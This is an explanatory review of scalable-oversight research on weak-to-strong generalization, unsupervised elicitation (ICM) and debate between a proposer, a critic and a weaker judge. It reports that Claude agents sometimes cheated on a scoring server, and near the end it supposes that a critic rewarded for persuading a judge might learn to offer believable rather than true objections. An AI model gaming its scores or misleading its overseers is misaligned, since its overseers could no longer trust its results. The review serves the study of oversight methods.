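Burns and colleagues improved results on language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were similar in size, the term helped little or did harm. In chess, training a series of models, each on labels from a slightly smaller one, worked better than training the large model directly on the small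 model's labels.

### Why the student doesn't copy every mistake

A large model has probably learned a lot about the task before it sees the supervisor's labels. Training on those labels then mainly teaches it which of its existing abilities to use. If the supervisor labels most true statements "true" and its mistakes follow no obvious pattern, the easiest rule for the model to learn may be to label true statements "true".

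Burns and colleagues found some support for this. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. But all the students copied some. They often agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right, so they must have repeated some of its errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85, the student must have copied at least 15 of the 30 mistakes.

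Longer training can make this worse. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the student had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, students improved more on their supervisors when the supervisors' errors were hard to imitate. A judge's habit of rejecting unfamiliar answers is probably easy to imitate, since a strong model can easily tell whether an answer looks conventional. Weak-to-strong training may therefore remove a judge's random errors but preserve its bias against unfamiliar answers.

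Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may overstate how well people could supervise much more capable models. Such models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than the students copied the mistakes of a small model. The students had also been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well. Knowledge that no person has would not be in the training text in the same way, and might be harder to bring out.

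### What later work has found

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later studies have adopted the same three steps. Much of the newer work is mathematical and supports the idea that the amount and type of error matter more than a simple count of mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error. It concludes that the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that in some conditions the student beats its supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. In other conditions, more labels help as long as the student is large enough.

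A less accurate supervisor can sometimes be the better one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that a student inherits only the supervisor errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose one supervisor wrongly rejects 10% of answers, all of them in unusual notation, and another mislabels 20% at random. The student could learn the first supervisor's rule against unusual notation, but the second supervisor's mistakes follow no rule it could learn, so the second may be the better teacher.

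*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to remove the bad labels before training. It uses the weak model's internal activations to predict which of that model's labels are correct, then trains the strong model on those. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the strong model's success to its use of features it learned in pretraining. However, the paper's mathematical model assumes that the strong model already has this knowledge, so the result doesn't show how often real models have it.

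The highest score came from AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving known methods, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

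That score does not mean the problem is nearly solved. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. The agents could submit attempts to a scoring server, and Anthropic found that they sometimes cheated on the scoring in unexpected ways. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, so nobody could search for methods this way on questions that only the strong model can answer.

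### Finding labels without a judge

If a judge's mistakes are the problem, one option is to do without the judge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

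score = α × (sum of log P(each label | its example and all the other labeled examples)) − number of contradictions.

P is the model's own probability, and α sets how much predictability counts.

Suppose there are four claims: 5 + 7 = 12, 5 + 7 = 14, 6 × 3 = 18 and 6 × 3 = 16. If they are labeled true, false, true and false, a model that sees any three claims with their labels can guess that "true" means correct arithmetic and predict the fourth label. If it gives each label a probability of 0.9, the natural logarithms of the four probabilities add up to −0.42. The labels false, true, true and false follow no obvious rule. If the model gives each of these a probability of 0.4, the sum is −3.67, so the first set of labels scores higher.

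Labeling all four claims "true" would also make the labels very predictable, but the rule against contradictions excludes this because 5 + 7 can't be both 12 and 14.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
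3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two examples and choose the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, usually undo the change, and do so more often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then train the model on the finished labels.

The table compares the resulting accuracy with the same models' accuracy using other labels. For the chat answers, the last column shows accuracy after training on one person's choice per pair, and the test used the majority choice of four people.

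| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Correct or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a grade-school math problem correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer to a question about a common misconception true? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Which chat answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

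On the blog task, unlike the others, the model was a better judge than the five human annotators, who were right only 60% of the time. Giving the model examples with human labels did not bring out its full ability, while ICM nearly matched the result from using correct labels.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. Another Claude reward model gave these scores, so they are only as reliable as that model's judgments.

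ICM failed when nothing in the task indicated which preference the researchers wanted. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as better. Llama 3.1 70B could surely have recognized the word "sun", but ICM did no better than guessing. ICM works only when the concept is "salient" to the model, meaning that it is the natural way for the model to sort the examples. Anthropic adds that ICM does not work with long inputs, because the model has to read many labeled examples at once.

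### Does consistency favor popular beliefs over true ones?

The ICM score does not measure whether statements are true. If popular beliefs are more predictable from one another than true statements are, popular beliefs will score higher.

Suppose that 90 of 100 claims are true and widely believed, and the other ten are widely believed but false. Labeling by truth and labeling by popular belief give the same result on the first 90. If the model gives each of the last ten labels a probability of 0.8 under the truth labeling and 0.9 under the popular-belief labeling, and the other probabilities are the same under both, the popular-belief labels score higher. Training the model on those labels would then teach it to repeat ten falsehoods, although it may already have had the information to label them correctly.

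ICM was 91% accurate on common misconceptions, but this is weak evidence that the method prefers truth to popular belief. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) that correct labels had leaked into this test. The consistency rule required ICM to predict the same label for answers that shared a correct label. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. ICM had to label all four true or all four false, so a model that recognized one mistake automatically got the other three right.

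Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of its labels for chat answers rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On the blog task, they measured the model's accuracy with no examples at about 75%, compared with the 65% first reported. With correct examples, it was about 78%. The model still beat the human annotators, but it had less hidden ability to bring out than it first seemed.

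Much simpler methods did nearly as well as ICM. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correct ones, probably because the examples made the task clear. Feeding the model's predictions back in as new examples and removing contradictions closed 83 to 100% of the gap. But when the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points, while the model's own labels mostly gave no improvement. Large amounts of correct data probably teach the model something new, which its own labels cannot do.

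The best test of whether such methods find the truth is in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The paper added distracting features to math problems that each had one right and one wrong solution. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. They usually lost less than five points when the distraction was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense.

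In another test, the models were asked whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except one type of ensemble gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Political leaning seems to have stood out more than accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard training, where a model learns from easy questions with reliable labels and then answers harder ones. This is like training the vault's reporter only on cases that people can judge. Easy-to-hard training was also unreliable. Combining the approaches sometimes helped but did not solve the problem.

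The methods were also overconfident. On a mix of math problems and political opinions, they assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the math, even though the opinions had no objectively correct answer. A developer who uses such a method because nobody can check the answers would have no easy way to notice these failures.

These tests used the simpler method of feeding predictions back in, along with several methods that read a model's internal activations. They did not include weak-to-strong training or ICM, which is slow to run. But ICM has the same weakness in principle, since labels that follow a character's opinion or a political leaning can be just as consistent and predictable as labels that follow the truth.

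### Adding a critic

In debate, one strong model answers a question and defends its answer, and another criticizes that answer before the weaker judge decides. The hope is that a mistake is easier to recognize once it has been pointed out, so the judge can catch flaws it would have missed alone.

Early results were mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine datasets in front of mostly weaker judges. They compared debate with "consultancy", where the judge hears from only one model, and with letting the judge answer alone.

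Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all types of task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Most judges also did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate.

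Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen. With only a consultant, judges usually accepted that answer whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but also somewhat more likely to reject correct ones.

Because strong models are usually right, rejecting slightly more of their correct answers can cancel out the benefit of rejecting many more of their wrong ones. On the questions without a hidden article, the strong model chose correctly 84% of the time. If debate helps the judge reject an extra 20% of the wrong answers, the judge gets 3.2 more verdicts right per 100 questions. Rejecting an extra 3.8% of the correct answers would erase this gain.

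The opponent in these debates always had to argue against the chosen answer, even when it was correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) let the critic agree instead. The proposer writes an answer, the critic says whether it thinks the answer is right, both argue their case, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

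The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One strong model acted as both proposer and critic, and the judge solved fewer of the problems than that model did. The last column shows the change in macro-F1 when the critic was added. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

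| Debater and judge | Task | Solved by debater | Solved by judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
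| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In a sample of correct verdicts reached with a critic, these judges did some checking of their own at least 91% of the time. gpt-oss-20B did so only 16 to 31% of the time with a critic, down from 67 to 82% without one, and mostly summarized what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more, or whether the pattern holds for other models.

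Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further argument made no measurable difference. With two independent consultants instead of one, the judge in the first Qwen pair did no better and the judge in the second did worse.

The first Qwen pair's 14-point gain was partly due to a poor prompt. The gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and to 3.3 points with the original prompt and a judge as large as the debaters. In both cases, the judge did better on its own than in the original setup, so the critic had less to add.

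### Does debate rescue correct answers or expose wrong ones?

Debate mostly exposes wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, it reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy and left false rejections about the same.

The results for one pair look different when compared with those of a judge that sees only the answer. This table shows how that judge's verdicts changed when it also saw the critic's first statement.

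| Debater and judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 points | −35.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +33.3 points | +8.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +3.4 points | −0.6 points |

Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct answers to puzzles it couldn't solve. With the critic, it accepted another third of the correct answers, and also slightly more of the wrong ones. Opus 4.6 solved about 60% of the puzzles, so for every 100 answers, Opus 4.5 accepted roughly 20 more correct ones and 3 more wrong ones. The other two successful judges were too lenient at first, and the critic mainly helped them reject wrong answers. So a good critic seems to correct whichever error the judge makes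 more often.

Judges may not need a critic to accept more correct answers. On the puzzles, the proposer's own explanation also helped judges recognize correct solutions. But it made them accept more wrong ones too, whereas the critic gave them reasons to reject a solution.

A judge can also reject a correct answer that both stronger models support. In some of the programming debates, the proposer and the critic agreed on the correct answer, but Qwen3.5-35B overruled them because of a counterexample it had made up, often with arithmetic mistakes. Its prompt included instructions to work through an example itself and to treat the proposer's defense as biased. Removing these and similar instructions improved its judgments of one-sided arguments by about 8 points. But gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format.

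Debate offers little protection against a mistake that the critic shares with the proposer. In one trial, on a math problem about handing out candy to 25 students, the proposer answered 300, which did not match the official answer. The critic still called the reasoning sound and the arithmetic verified. The same model played both roles, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

Neither study trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge would have the same incentive as the vault's reporter, and might learn to raise objections the judge finds believable instead of those the critic knows to be true.
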